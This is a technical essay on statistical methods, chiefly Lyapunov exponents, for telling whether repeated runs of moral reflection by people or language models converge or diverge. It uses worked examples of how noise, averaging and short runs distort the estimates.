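With the narrow range, D in the six-agent example falls only from 35.3 to 30. The disagreement inside each group has vanished, but most of the pairs in the average are from different groups, and the distance between the groups has not changed. D can even stay flat, as in the first section's example of two groups with the same D as an even scatter. The promise runs could split into two unanimous groups between rounds 2 and 16 while the curve stayed level at about 21 points, and a researcher who saw only the curve would conclude that reflection had no effect.

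Histograms of the ratings at each length would show one hump turning into two. The researcher can also split D into the average distances within and between groups, but she then has to decide which runs form a group. If she decides after seeing the endpoints, she can find groups in almost any set of twenty ratings. It is safer to form the groups from half of the reruns and check them on the other half.

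Averaging over different questions can hide just as much. In his paper on spectral reduction, Peña builds two artificial systems, each with two parts, such as a large-scale and a small-scale one. The average error follows the same logistic curve in both systems. In the first, the two parts lose their predictability together. In the second, when the average error is at 50 percent of its ceiling, one part's error is at about 70 percent and the other's is at about 30. If D averages over a question about promises and a question about lying, a smooth curve might likewise combine one question on which runs quickly diverge with another on which they hardly move.

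### Shrinking for the wrong reasons

Runs can also appear to converge when their moral views have not, for example by drifting toward hedged or stock answers. After sixteen rounds of objections, a model may respond to every wording of a question by saying that it depends on the circumstances and giving a rating of 50. The spread is then zero because every run has avoided answering.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) gives direct evidence on moral verdicts, although the study varied a model's training and prompt, not the length of reflection. When the two options in ambiguous dilemmas swapped places, the small language model Gemma-4 4B changed its verdict in 14.3 percent of cases. With four carefully chosen sample answers in the prompt, it did so in only 2.1 percent. But with those samples it also called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up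 from 5. A verdict of "irresolvable" is the same in either order, so some of the consistency may have come from the model declaring ties more often.

Stock phrasing can distort measurements of the distance between texts. De Kuthy Meurers and his co-authors also trained the model to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, judged them in pairs, and learned to write more like the winners. Its answers became plainer and more commanding, with shorter sentences and many more uses of "must" and "should". Each prompt assigned one of five ethical theories, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism, but 86 percent of the stylistic features changed in the same direction under all five. If runs of reflection drift into a shared style like this, the measured distance between their texts may shrink even while a Kantian run and a utilitarian run still give opposite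 verdicts.

A reasoner may also stop changing its view. If every run ignores objections from round 6 onward, D stays where it was and looks like a plateau. It can look like convergence if the researcher compares only each run's latest message. Suppose half of the runs are at 30 and half at 70, and all of them reply to each new objection with "My view has not changed." The distance between these identical messages is zero, but the ratings are still 40 points apart. The researcher could distinguish a settled view from a stuck one by inserting an argument that ought to move any reasonable person a little, such as the news that the dead friend had released the promiser from the promise. If a run's view doesn't change at all in response, the run has stopped reflecting.

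Spread can also shrink because ratings reach the end of the scale. Suppose two runs start at 80 and 90 on a scale that ends at 100, and each rises by 5 points a round. After two rounds they are at 90 and 100. The second run can't go any higher, so the gap falls to 5 after the third round and 0 after the fourth. Without the ceiling, the ratings would still be 10 points apart. Similarly, several runs that all reach "completely acceptable" on a 7-point scale may differ in how strong that view is and in what they would give up for it.

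### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose none of these false causes applies and twenty runs settle on 60. The rule that moves each rating a fifth of the way toward 60 is x(t+1) = 0.8 × x(t) + 12. If the constant is changed from 12 to 4, all runs settle on 20 instead. The constant cancels when one run's position is subtracted from another's, so the two rules produce the same spread at every length. At most one of them leads to the right rating, and D(T) cannot be used to tell which, if either, does.

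The training experiment is an example of this. After training, swapping the options changed the verdict on ambiguous dilemmas in 6.6 percent of cases, less than half as often as before. But the model's accuracy at picking the moral of a fable from five candidates fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. It sided with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44.0 percent, down from 45.3) and accepted the user's framing more often (7.5 percent, up from 5.2). De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can improve consistency under reordering without improving the moral judgment that the consistency is supposed to indicate. Picking the moral of a fable is a limited test of moral judgment, though it is one of the few with agreed answers.

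Agreement still has some value as evidence. If runs from opposed convictions all end at 60, the conclusion did not depend on those convictions, which removes one reason to distrust it. How much further the agreement supports the conclusion depends on whether the runs could have made the same mistake. Twenty people from different traditions who reach the same conclusion separately are better evidence than twenty runs of one language model, which share the same training and so many of the same errors. More reflection would not remove an error that every run shares, and could make it look more secure.

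### When spread rises and then falls

A difference can grow for many steps in a system that eventually removes it. Suppose that the state of a run consists of two numbers, the current rating and the weight of considerations that the reasoner has noticed but not yet taken into account. If the difference between two runs is u in the rating and v in these considerations, each round turns it into

u(t+1) = 0.9 × u(t) + v(t)
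v(t+1) = 0.9 × v(t).

In matrix form, the rows are (0.9, 1) and (0, 0.9). Both numbers shrink by 10 percent a round, but the difference in considerations is also added to the difference in ratings. If two runs start with equal ratings and one has noticed one more unit of considerations, the starting difference is (0, 1). After t rounds it is (t × 0.9^(t−1), 0.9^t). Its size is the square root of the sum of the squares of these two numbers.

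| Round | Difference in rating | Difference in considerations | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 3.28 | 0.59 | 3.33 |
| 9 | 3.87 | 0.39 | 3.89 |
| 10 | 3.87 | 0.35 | 3.89 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 0.12 | 2.70 |
| 35 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.29 |

The gap grows to about 3.9 times its original size around round 9 and doesn't fall below that original size until round 35. A ten-round study would show divergence, perhaps followed by a plateau. Its finite-time Lyapunov exponent would be ln(3.89)/10, or about +0.14 per round, whereas the true long-run exponent is ln 0.9, about −0.105. If the initial difference is instead (1, 0), meaning different ratings but the same considerations, the gap shrinks from the first round and is 0.35 after ten. So harmless-looking changes in wording can produce opposite curves for the same reasoner,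 with the gap shrinking from the start if the wording shifts the first rating and growing at first if it brings an extra consideration to mind.

Mathematicians call such a matrix *non-normal*, which means that multiplying it by its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged) gives a different result depending on the order. Long-run growth or decay depends on a matrix's *eigenvalues*, the factors by which it stretches the directions that it does not turn. Here the only eigenvalue is 0.9, so everything eventually decays. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) explains that the eigenvalues of a non-normal system do not rule out growth before then.

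Temporary growth can peak at different heights even when it finally fades at the same rate. Saiprasad, Troude and Sornette (2026), in *Inferring Non-Normal Amplification Geometry from Multivariate Time Series*, show this with two quantities that decay continuously at rates of 1 and 2, the second feeding the first with strength α. If the first starts at 0 and the second at 1, the first rises to a peak of α/4 at time ln 2, about 0.69, and then dies away. With the same decay rates, the peak is 2.5 when α = 10 and 25 when α = 100. They also note that such a system can produce repeated bursts when small random disturbances keep arriving. Similarly, a reasoner who keeps meeting new considerations could show several bursts of disagreement without lasting divergence.

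*Non-Normal Interactions Create Socio-Economic Bubbles* (2022) uses the same mechanism in a model of people who influence one another's choices, to explain bubbles that grow and burst. The initial growth is exponential, so on a logarithmic axis it would make the same straight line as chaos. The initial-size test from the last section would not tell them apart within a short study, since smaller starting differences grow in the same proportion. The later fall distinguishes the two, but the researcher sees it only if the runs are long enough. The matrix example gives no general rule for that length, since replacing 0.9 with 0.99 delays the peak from about round 9 to about round 99.

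### Long agreement in a system that is unstable

The opposite mistake is also possible. In *Convergent Chaos* (2017), Pradas, Pumir and colleagues simulated small particles moving along a closed loop in a turbulent fluid. The fluid's velocity varies randomly with place and time, and each particle adjusts to it with a delay. At the settings they chose, the Lyapunov exponent is positive, so nearby particles must separate in the long run. This is expected to take about 15 times as long as a particle takes to adjust to the fluid.

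Many of the simulation's 15,000 particles instead came together and stayed together far longer than expected. For more than half of the time, 10 percent of them were inside a stretch 1/4,000 the length of the line, and at some moments up to 70 percent were. After 51.2 units, more than three times the expected separation time, about a third of the finite-time exponents were still negative. A simulation of particles floating on a surface showed similar clustering. A million particles started one to a pixel, and later nearly 30,000 of them were in a single pixel.

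Part of the explanation is that a finite-time exponent averages the local stretching and shrinking along a run's path. Some paths happen to include long periods of shrinking, and larger sets of runs tend to contain more extreme cases. Pradas and colleagues found that the gap between the lowest exponent in a large set and the true value shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the length of the run, so quadrupling the length halves the gap. They conclude that a positive Lyapunov exponent need not mean sensitivity to starting conditions over the finite times that matter in practice.

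Runs of reflection may lack some of the conditions that helped the particles cluster. Neighbouring particles are in the same part of the same fluid and receive nearly the same random pushes, as if two runs shared random draws. Two people who reflect separately meet different accidents, which would tend to break up a cluster. The settings were also only 25 percent above the threshold at which the system becomes unstable, where the effect is likely to be strong. Even so, twenty runs on reworded versions of the promise question could agree closely through all sixteen rounds because their starting point lies in a region where differences shrink for a long time. Runs from another question, or from the same question with different opening considerations, might separate within three rounds.

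## How is a finite-time Lyapunov exponent estimated from a set of runs?

Two limits define the Lyapunov exponent, and their order matters. If d(t) is the gap between two runs after t steps, then

λ = lim(t→∞) lim(d(0)→0) (1/t) × ln(d(t)/d(0)).

The inner limit shrinks the starting gap to zero at fixed t, before the outer limit lets t grow. If the order were reversed, no bounded system could have a positive exponent. For example, a gap of 0.01 points on a 100-point scale can grow by a factor of 10,000 at most, and ln 10,000 is 9.2. The exponent therefore can't exceed 0.092 per round over 100 rounds, or 0.0092 over 1,000 rounds, even if the gap doubled every round until it filled the scale.

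The finite-time exponent drops the limit in t:

γ(T) = (1/T) × ln(d(T)/d(0)).

In theory the initial gap d(0) should still be vanishingly small, but experimenters have to use the smallest gap they can produce and measure. The result is a rate per unit of length, so researchers have to state the unit. A value of 0.05 per round is 0.0001 per token if a round takes 500 tokens. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), nobody has measured the exponent for text that a language model writes token by token.

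### Every start has its own exponent

A system has one largest Lyapunov exponent if nearly all its runs end up on the same attractor, but it has many finite-time exponents, because the rate depends on where a pair of runs starts. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, in *Predictability*, give a rule for which we can work out the whole distribution. A number x between 0 and 1 becomes x/a if it is at most a, and (1 − x)/(1 − a) otherwise. With a = 0.3, the rule stretches small gaps by a factor of 3.33 on the short part of the interval and 1.43 on the long part. A typical run spends 30 percent of its steps on the short part, so

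λ = 0.3 × ln 3.33 + 0.7 × ln 1.43 = 0.61 per step.

Over a few steps, a run may land on the short part more or less often than it does in the long run. The standard deviation of γ(T) is 0.39/√T, which is 0.19 for four steps, 0.10 for sixteen and 0.04 for a hundred. Two experimenters who each followed a single pair for sixteen steps could easily report 0.5 and 0.7 for the same rule. Quadrupling the number of steps halves the standard deviation. This also holds approximately in any system where growth at one step is only weakly related to growth at distant steps.

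If runs can settle in different basins, the distribution of exponents need not narrow to a single value. Runs might converge quickly in one basin and slowly in another, and a histogram of the exponents would then keep two peaks however long the runs were. A researcher who reports only the average exponent for the promise question could miss this, so she should plot the exponents of all pairs.

### Following pairs of runs

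The most direct procedure pairs each run with a second run that has a slightly different starting point. The researcher records the gap d(t) between the two runs at every reading, averages log d(t) over all pairs, and fits a straight line to the averages against length of reflection. The slope of the line estimates the exponent.

Estimating the exponent requires taking the logarithm of each pair's growth factor before averaging. Suppose the runs in each of two pairs start 2 points apart. Over ten rounds, one pair's gap grows by a factor of e², to 14.8 points, and the other's shrinks by the same factor, to 0.27 points. The log growths are 2 and −2, so their mean is 0 and the estimated exponent is 0 per round. Averaging the gaps first gives a rise from 2 points to 7.5, a log growth of 1.325. Dividing by ten gives an apparent exponent of 0.13 per round, even though half of the pairs converge.

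When the pairs start equally far apart, the log of the mean gap rises at least as much as the mean of the log gaps. If log growth over T steps roughly follows a bell curve with variance μT, the log of the mean gap grows at a rate of λ + μ/2. In the rule above, the log of the mean gap grows at 0.69 per step whether a is 0.3 or 0.05, but the exponent, which is the growth rate of the mean log gap, is 0.61 for a = 0.3 and only 0.20 for a = 0.05. The rare pairs that repeatedly land on the short part dominate the mean, and a sample of a few hundred pairs would probably miss them. The measured slope would then depend on the number of pairs sampled.

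The mean of the logs describes a typical pair and converges to the Lyapunov exponent. The log of the mean describes average disagreement, which is what D(T) measures and may matter more to anyone who must act on the conclusions. But the slope of ln D(T) estimates the Lyapunov exponent only if disagreement grows at about the same rate in all pairs.

Shimao and colleagues fitted their slopes to the log of the mean, so a few rapidly separating committees could produce much of the growth. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a type of neural network, recommends the mean of the logs for paired runs. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai also plot an average distance, without logarithms, between a model's internal states under different wordings. It rises from 0.17 at the model's input to 6.70 at layer 27, but it is plotted against depth within the model, not length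 of discussion, and they use the curve only to choose where to intervene.

Two partners may give exactly the same rating, which leaves a gap of zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Jalan and colleagues add a tiny constant to every gap before taking logs, about e⁻¹⁵ in one set of experiments, to match the computer's rounding error. Moral ratings have no such natural constant. If two pairs out of ten have a gap of zero, replacing zero with 1 point instead of 0.01 points raises the mean log by 0.92, as much as if every gap had grown by a factor of 2.5. The researcher should at least repeat the analysis with several constants.

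The line should cover only the part of the curve where growth is steady, because a longer window underestimates the early growth rate. The logistic curve from the last section has a starting spread of 2 points, a ceiling of 33 and a true early growth rate of 0.5 per round. Dividing its log growth by the number of rounds gives 0.45 over the first two rounds, 0.42 over four, 0.32 over eight and 0.17 over sixteen. Under the logistic law, the growth rate has already fallen by a tenth when spread reaches a tenth of its ceiling. A sensible rule is to end the window when the average gap reaches some small, fixed fraction of the unrelated-start spread, and to choose the fraction before looking at the curves. The final gap alone can't replace the slope because, as Jalan and colleagues point out, it depends on the size of the attractor. A weakly chaotic system with a large attractor can end with a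 larger gap than a strongly chaotic one with a small attractor.

The window may also need to start late, because a perturbation usually points in an arbitrary direction at first and takes time to turn toward the direction in which gaps grow fastest. Boffetta and colleagues, in their study of drifting particles, call this the waiting time and note that it isn't known in advance and can vary with the starting point. In a system with many interacting parts, it can be as long as the period over which prediction is possible, 1/λ, and then there may be no period of steady growth to fit.

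The researcher can estimate the slope's uncertainty with a *bootstrap*. She draws a new sample of the same size from her runs, with replacement, recomputes the curve and its slope, and repeats this about a thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the slopes gives an approximate confidence interval. She must resample runs rather than the pairs that D(T) averages, because twenty runs make 190 pairs and a single unusual run affects nineteen of them. Treating the pairs as independent would make the slope look far more certain than it is. Shimao and colleagues resample whole committee runs where they report intervals.

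### Shrinking the gap back

An experimenter can repeatedly shrink the gap between two runs instead of stopping when it becomes large. Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published the standard method in 1980. The experimenter runs a system and a slightly displaced copy for a short time, records the logarithm of the factor by which the gap grew, and moves the copy back along the line between the two until the gap has its original size. The average logarithm over many repetitions, divided by the length of each stretch, estimates the exponent.

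The table shows the first five repetitions for the chaotic rule x(t+1) = 4 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)), starting at 0.3 with the gap reset to 0.001 before every step.

| Step | Position before the step | Gap after the step | Log growth | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.00160 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.840 | 0.00272 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.538 | 0.00030 | −1.21 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.00396 | 1.38 | 0.41 |
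| 5 | 0.022 | 0.00382 | 1.34 | 0.59 |

The long-run value is ln 2, or about 0.69. The third step nearly cancels the growth from the first two because the run is then close to 0.5, where the rule moves neighbouring points closer together.

Ho, Armúa and Berera (2019), in *Fluctuations of Lyapunov exponents in homogeneous and isotropic turbulence*, applied the method to simulated turbulent fluids. They changed the fluid's velocities slightly, ran both versions for 0.1 units of time, took the logarithm of the growth in the difference, and reset the difference before repeating. One long simulation gave 11,863 finite-time exponents, and averaging them gives the mean of the logs. Their distribution was close to a bell curve, and the average hardly changed with different time steps. The direct method follows one difference until the two fluids are no longer correlated, which takes a lot of computing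 and yields a single exponent. Ho and colleagues write that researchers who used it had not noticed how strongly the exponent fluctuates.

The same is hard to do with a text. Suppose that after one round of reflection a run has written that the promise still binds because the friend relied on it, while its partner has written that promises lapse at death. There is no transcript a tenth of the way from one to the other. The researcher could set the partner's rating to within a point of the original run's, but the partner's transcript would still contain its own arguments, and its rating could return to the old value a round later.

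Experimenters can control the size of the first difference between runs. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) altered the lists of numbers that represent a prompt inside a language model, not its words, so that every change had the same size. The runs then separated in jumps. Once runs have written different words, however, the same problem returns, because their texts must differ by at least one word fragment. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai displaced a model's internal activity by set fractions of its size. Of the 604 trials in which the text changed, 462 used the two largest displacements, 30 and 100 percent. Smaller displacements usually left the next ten word fragments unchanged.

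A researcher can get the wrong exponent by making a fresh copy of the transcript at every round, rewording one sentence, letting both versions run for a round and recording how much the difference grows. This method keeps the differences small but discards their direction. In the last section's example of ratings and unweighed considerations, every difference eventually shrinks, and the exponent is −0.105 per round. But if the rewording always adds one new consideration, the difference grows by a factor of 1.35 in the following round, so the method would give +0.30 per round no matter how many rounds the researcher averaged.

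### Finding near-repeats in one long record

Astronomers and physiologists often have a single record and no way to run the system again. They can look for two moments when the system was in nearly the same state and treat the stretches that followed as a pair of runs. A researcher who has only one quantity, such as a rating, can describe the state by several successive values, for example the last three ratings.

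The method Alan Wolf and colleagues published in 1985 follows one neighbour of the current path until the two have moved too far apart, then replaces it with another close neighbour in roughly the same direction, and averages the log growth of the distance. Michael Rosenstein and colleagues (1993) took the nearest neighbour of every point in the record, excluding points close to it in time, and averaged the logarithms of the later distances between the pairs. Holger Kantz (1994) used all neighbours within a chosen radius, averaged their distances, took the logarithm, and then averaged the logarithms over the record.

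All three methods need a system that keeps returning close to its earlier states, which reflection seldom does. A person's rating may return to 50, but by then she has considered new arguments and can't unlearn them. A language model's transcript gets longer every round. Sixteen rounds also give only sixteen points, and most points that are close in state are also close in time. Near-repeats might occur in a reasoner that forgets its earlier arguments or has settled into a cycle. But if someone alternates forever between exactly the same two positions, each return is identical to the last, so there is no initial difference whose growth could be measured.

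A program that estimates the exponent will return a number even if the system isn't chaotic. Schreiber warns against assuming chaos and then reading the growth of uncertainty as a Lyapunov exponent, because there are many ways to get a spurious result. He mentions published forecasts of Salt Lake data that relied on a method from chaos theory. Continuing the trend of the last two observations gave errors about half as large.

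### Timing growth at each size

The finite-size exponent reverses the measurement. Instead of asking how much a gap grows in a fixed time, the researcher asks how long it takes to grow by a fixed factor r, usually 2 or √2. If a gap of size δ takes τ rounds on average to reach rδ, the exponent at that size is

λ(δ) = ln r / τ.

*Predictability in the large* introduced the finite-size exponent and showed that it becomes the ordinary Lyapunov exponent as δ goes to zero. At larger δ, it can distinguish between the kinds of growth described in earlier sections. The table gives the number of rounds a gap takes to double, with the finite-size exponent in brackets. The random walk has steps with a standard deviation of 3 points, and its figures are for the root-mean-square gap.

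| Process | From 3 to 6 points | From 6 to 12 points | From 12 to 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth at 0.5 per round | 1.4 (0.50) | 1.4 (0.50) | 1.4 (0.50) |
| Steady drift apart at 2 points per round | 1.5 (0.46) | 3 (0.23) | 6 (0.12) |
| Random walk | 1.5 (0.46) | 6 (0.12) | 24 (0.03) |

At 3 points the three are almost indistinguishable, which is why a single doubling time is of little use.

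The ordinary exponent can also describe the wrong scale. The atmosphere's exponent is large because small convective currents are very unstable, yet forecasts of large-scale weather are possible for about ten days. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* concludes that the ordinary exponent may play no role when the initial error isn't very small. Similarly, two transcripts of reflection may differ in wording from the first sentence while their verdicts stay close for many rounds.

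Averaging at a fixed time can mix pairs of runs at different stages of separation, a problem that averaging at a fixed size also avoids. After eight rounds, some pairs may be 1 point apart and still separating exponentially, while others are 30 points apart and can hardly separate further. Boffetta and colleagues warn in their review that the average of such pairs can show a pattern of growth that no individual pair follows.

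The finite-size exponent is better suited to texts because the researcher doesn't have to shrink any gaps. In one version, she starts each pair of runs very close together, lets them separate undisturbed, and notes when the gap first reaches 4 points, then 8, 16 and 32. Because she takes ratings only once per round, the gap often overshoots these marks. If it goes from 4 points straight to 11, the growth to record is ln(11/4), or 1.01, not ln 2. The finite-size exponent depends more than the ordinary exponent on how she measures distance, so switching from ratings to a comparison of texts could change the result.

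Leaving out pairs that never reach the next size raises the estimate. Suppose ten pairs are 8 points apart. Five reach 16 points after four rounds each, and the other five still haven't after sixteen. Counting only the first five gives an exponent of ln 2/4, or 0.17 per round. Counting all ten gives five doublings in 100 rounds, so the exponent is 5 ln 2/100, or 0.035 per round.

Pairs that never reach the chosen gap can be the most informative part of the data. Boffetta and colleagues simulated particles drifting in a winding current like the Gulf Stream, which the particles could cross at some settings but not at others. Maps of finite-size exponents showed this change, while maps of finite-time exponents did not. Pairs that never got as far apart as the width of the current had a finite-size exponent of zero, and the regions where this happened disappeared once particles could cross. A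 researcher could look for boundaries between moral positions in the same way, by choosing a gap about as wide as the distance between two opposed verdicts and marking the starting points from which no pair reaches it.

### Measuring how fast runs converge

When runs draw together, the gap soon becomes too small to measure. *Equation-Free Period-Aware Forecast-Error Contraction for Estimating Negative Largest Lyapunov Exponents* (Velichko, N'Gbo and Pham, August 2026) presents a method for this case. The method needs many short runs from different starting points, but no knowledge of the rule that governs them.

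They set aside part of the runs for testing. For each test run, they find the three other runs with the most similar recent history and use the average of what those did next as a forecast. In a system where runs converge, forecasts further ahead are more accurate because all the runs approach the same state. They again average the logs of the errors at each distance ahead, and the slope of that average against distance is the estimated exponent.

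When runs follow a cycle, the error can go up and down as it shrinks, so the method detects the length of the cycle and compares errors only at the same point in it. For a reasoner that alternates between loyalty and consequences, this would mean comparing errors every second round. The early part of a run can give an almost perfectly straight line with the wrong slope, so the method also repeats the fit after discarding different amounts of it and accepts a slope only if at least two neighbouring cutoffs agree.

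The easiest test was the rule x(t+1) = 2.7 × x(t) × (1 − x(t)), in which every typical run ends at 0.63. The true exponent is ln 0.7, or −0.3567, and 500 short runs gave the same value to six decimal places. The next test varied the multiplier between 3.5 and 4, with 5,000 runs for each value. The exponent was negative for 112 values, and the method accepted 92 of them. Its average error was 0.025, although half of the errors were below 0.005, and the method did worst where runs converged fastest. The other test system had two variables, and its exponent was negative at 948 settings. Using one observed quantity at a time, the method accepted between 83 and 90 percent of those settings, with average errors of 0.009 to 0.011.

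Wrong estimates tended to be too close to zero, so the method would more often understate convergence than exaggerate it. Velichko and colleagues tested it only on noise-free mathematical rules, and they expect noise to hide the fastest convergence first. Moral ratings would be a hard case because noise could hide the convergence after very few rounds. If runs start 25 points apart, identical reruns differ by 18 points, and each round removes a fifth of the gap, the gap shrinks to the noise level in less than two rounds.

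## How do short and noisy runs distort the estimate?

Velichko and colleagues tested their method on hundreds or thousands of noiseless runs. A study of moral reflection might have twenty runs of sixteen rounds each, and a model that gives a slightly different rating when asked the same question again. An exponent estimated from such data can have the wrong size and even the wrong sign.

### How many doublings a fit needs

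Exponential growth is visible only between the noise floor and the level where saturation begins to slow it. Suppose ratings have a ceiling of 33 points and the researcher stops fitting at a fifth of that, 6.6 points. If the noise floor is 2 points, the gap between ratings can double only 1.7 times within that range. Four doublings would require a noise floor of about 0.4 points, which is less than the one-point step between whole-number ratings.

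A run in which the spread doubles only once can't show which law the growth follows. Suppose the spread grows as the square root of length, from 5 points at round 4 to 10 at round 16. An exponential curve through the same two points stays within 12 percent of the square-root curve between those rounds. If the spread instead grows eightfold, from round 1 to round 64, the square-root curve is 2.4 times as high as the exponential one at round 15, and even noisy data would be enough to tell them apart. Three doublings therefore seem close to the minimum. At a growth rate of 0.05 per round, they take 42 rounds.

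Eckmann and Ruelle (1992), in *Fundamental limitations for estimating dimensions and Lyapunov exponents in dynamical systems*, derived a requirement for the case where the researcher has one long record and searches it for near-repeats. Suppose the attractor has size L and dimension m, where m is 1 for a curve, 2 for a surface, and possibly a fraction for a chaotic attractor. About a fraction (r/L)^m of all readings then lie within a distance r of any given reading. To find even one neighbour, the record needs N readings with

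N > (L/r)^m.

If a neighbour has to lie within a tenth of the attractor's size, a run needs more than 10 readings for a curve, 1,000 for three dimensions and a million for six. Sixteen readings are enough for at most 1.2 dimensions, even before the researcher excludes neighbours from consecutive rounds. Adding readings stops helping once noise hides all gaps smaller than r.

A researcher who deliberately starts her runs close together doesn't have to search for neighbours, but her pairs measure growth only near one question.

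### The exponent of a random walk

The slopes given earlier for a fit over rounds 3 to 20, 0.051 per round for square-root growth and 0.102 for linear growth, follow from the growth formulas alone. If D(T) = c√T, then ln D = ln c + ½ ln T. The average round is 11.5, so the fitted slope is the sum of (T − 11.5) × ½ ln T over the eighteen rounds, 24.66, divided by the sum of (T − 11.5)², 484.5, which gives 0.051. For linear growth, the first sum is 49.33, which gives 0.102. Neither process is unstable, but both produce a positive "exponent".

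The fit would also look convincing, because the straight line accounts for 94 percent of the variation in ln D. The mistake becomes clear when the line is extrapolated to round 60. Its slope of 0.051 implies a spread 7.7 times that at round 20, whereas the square-root law implies 1.7 times.

The fitted slope also depends on which rounds the researcher includes.

| Rounds in the fit | Spread grows as √T | Spread grows in proportion to T | Spread grows by 5 percent a round |
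|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0.196 | 0.391 | 0.049 |
| 3 to 20 | 0.051 | 0.102 | 0.049 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.034 | 0.069 | 0.049 |
| 16 to 20 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.049 |

Only true exponential growth gives the same slope in every row, but over rounds 3 to 20 the random walk is almost indistinguishable from 5 percent growth.

Some published slopes are in this range. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Chaotic Dynamics in Multi-LLM Deliberation*, call such a slope an "empirical Lyapunov exponent" and identify two separate sources of instability in their committees: assigning members different roles and mixing different models. Two of their four slopes on health financing, 0.052 and 0.054, nearly equal the random walk's.

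Step size cannot explain the differences between the committees' slopes. The constant c cancels in the fit, so a random walk has the same slope whether its steps are large or small. A committee with a slope of 0.095 must differ from one with a slope of 0.022 in some other way, such as steady drift in different directions or a larger initial gap.

### Noise in the reading and noise in the reflection

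Two kinds of noise have opposite effects on the estimate. Suppose a researcher makes two copies of a model's transcript at round 4 and asks for a rating in each, and the ratings are 62 and 58. This difference is *reading noise*, and it doesn't affect what the run does at round 5. *Reflection noise* changes the run itself. For example, the model may happen to pick a word that leads it to mention the dead friend's children, and that consideration stays in the transcript for all later rounds.

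Reruns from an identical start contain both rating noise and reflection noise. If ratings from copies of one transcript differ by 5 points, final ratings from identical reruns differ by 18 points, and both differences roughly follow bell curves, then reflection noise alone accounts for √(18² − 5²), or about 17.3 points.

Reading noise flattens the early part of the curve. Suppose the true gap between paired runs starts at 0.5 points and doubles every round, reaching 16 after five rounds, and each rating has a reading error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The measured root-mean-square gaps are then 4.3, 4.4, 4.7, 5.8, 9.1 and 16.6 points. A straight line fitted to their logarithms has a slope of 0.26 per round, although the true rate is 0.69. Researchers could estimate the error from repeated readings and subtract it, but this works only once the gap is large. After the first round,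 the measured squared gap is 19, of which 18 is error. With twenty pairs, the uncertainty in that 19 is about 6, which is too large to detect the true squared gap of 1.

Reading noise can also create apparent growth if the researcher selects pairs because their ratings match. Suppose two runs are at exactly the same position throughout, and she picks them because both are rated 50 at round 1. Their measured gap then jumps from zero at round 1 to about 3.4 points on average at round 2.

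Reflection noise makes the textbook exponent diverge. Schreiber points out that this happens even with an arbitrarily small amount of noise, because the definition takes the initial gap to zero before it lets the time grow. The earlier rule x(t+1) = 0.9 × x(t) + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, has an exponent of −0.105 when the runs share the same noise. With independent noise, the typical gap between two runs is 0.14 after one step and 0.32 after twenty, almost regardless of how close they started. Dividing these gaps by a smaller and smaller starting gap gives a larger and larger exponent.

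| Starting gap | Exponent over 1 step | Exponent over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.17 |
| 0.0001 | 7.3 | 0.40 |
| 0.00000001 | 16.5 | 0.86 |

A researcher could get any positive value from this rule by starting the runs close enough together. Schreiber adds that with little noise, runs may still separate exponentially over a range of gap sizes, and methods that compare neighbouring runs measure the rate in that range. This rate, like the finite-size exponent, depends on how one measures position.

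Alternatively, the researcher can estimate the rule itself by fitting a flexible curve that predicts a run's next position from its present one. She then averages the logarithm of the curve's absolute slope over every position the run visited. The method extends to systems with several variables. *Convergence rates and data requirements for Jacobian-based estimates of Lyapunov exponents* (Ellner, Gallant and colleagues, 1991) showed that an estimate of this type converges to the true exponent even when random disturbances act on the system.

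This approach handles even heavy reflection noise well, but it assumes that reading errors are negligible. In the example, the correct curve is a line with slope 0.9. If each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the fitted slope tends to 0.76 however long the record is, and the exponent comes out as −0.28 instead of −0.105. A short record causes a similar error even with perfect readings. By the standard approximation for the bias, the average slope fitted to sixteen readings is too low by (1 + 3 × 0.9)/16, which makes it about 0.67 instead of 0.9. The exponent is then about −0.40, and the runs seem to converge nearly four times as fast as they really do.

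### Twenty runs are a small sample

Even if every run's position is read perfectly, D still has sampling error, because another twenty runs would give a different D. If positions follow a bell curve, the standard error of D from twenty runs is about 16 percent of its value.

Suppose spread is 10 points among twenty runs that stopped at round 4, and 15 among another twenty that stopped at round 16. The estimated rise is 50 percent, but the standard error of the ratio is about 23 percent, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 5 percent to a rise of 137 percent. If reflection had no effect on spread, a difference at least this large in either direction would turn up in about one experiment in twelve. To detect a true 50 percent rise four times out of five, the researcher would need about fifty runs at each length.

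In a within-run curve, the same twenty runs supply the spread at both lengths being compared, so much of the error may cancel. But errors at neighbouring rounds are also similar, and one unusual run can lift the whole second half of the curve. An ordinary line fit treats the readings as independent and so underestimates the error in the slope. Bootstrapping over whole runs avoids this problem, but resampling pieces of one run does not, because each round depends on the one before it.

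The error can be much larger when runs end in separate groups. Suppose one run in twenty, on average, ends at 70 and the others end at 30. The expected spread is 3.8 points. In 36 percent of twenty-run experiments, every run would end at 30 and D would be zero. In another 38 percent, one run would end at 70 and D would be 4. In the rest, D would be at least 7.6. If we compared two experiments at different lengths, longer reflection could easily appear to have removed all disagreement or doubled it, even if the expected spread were the same at both.

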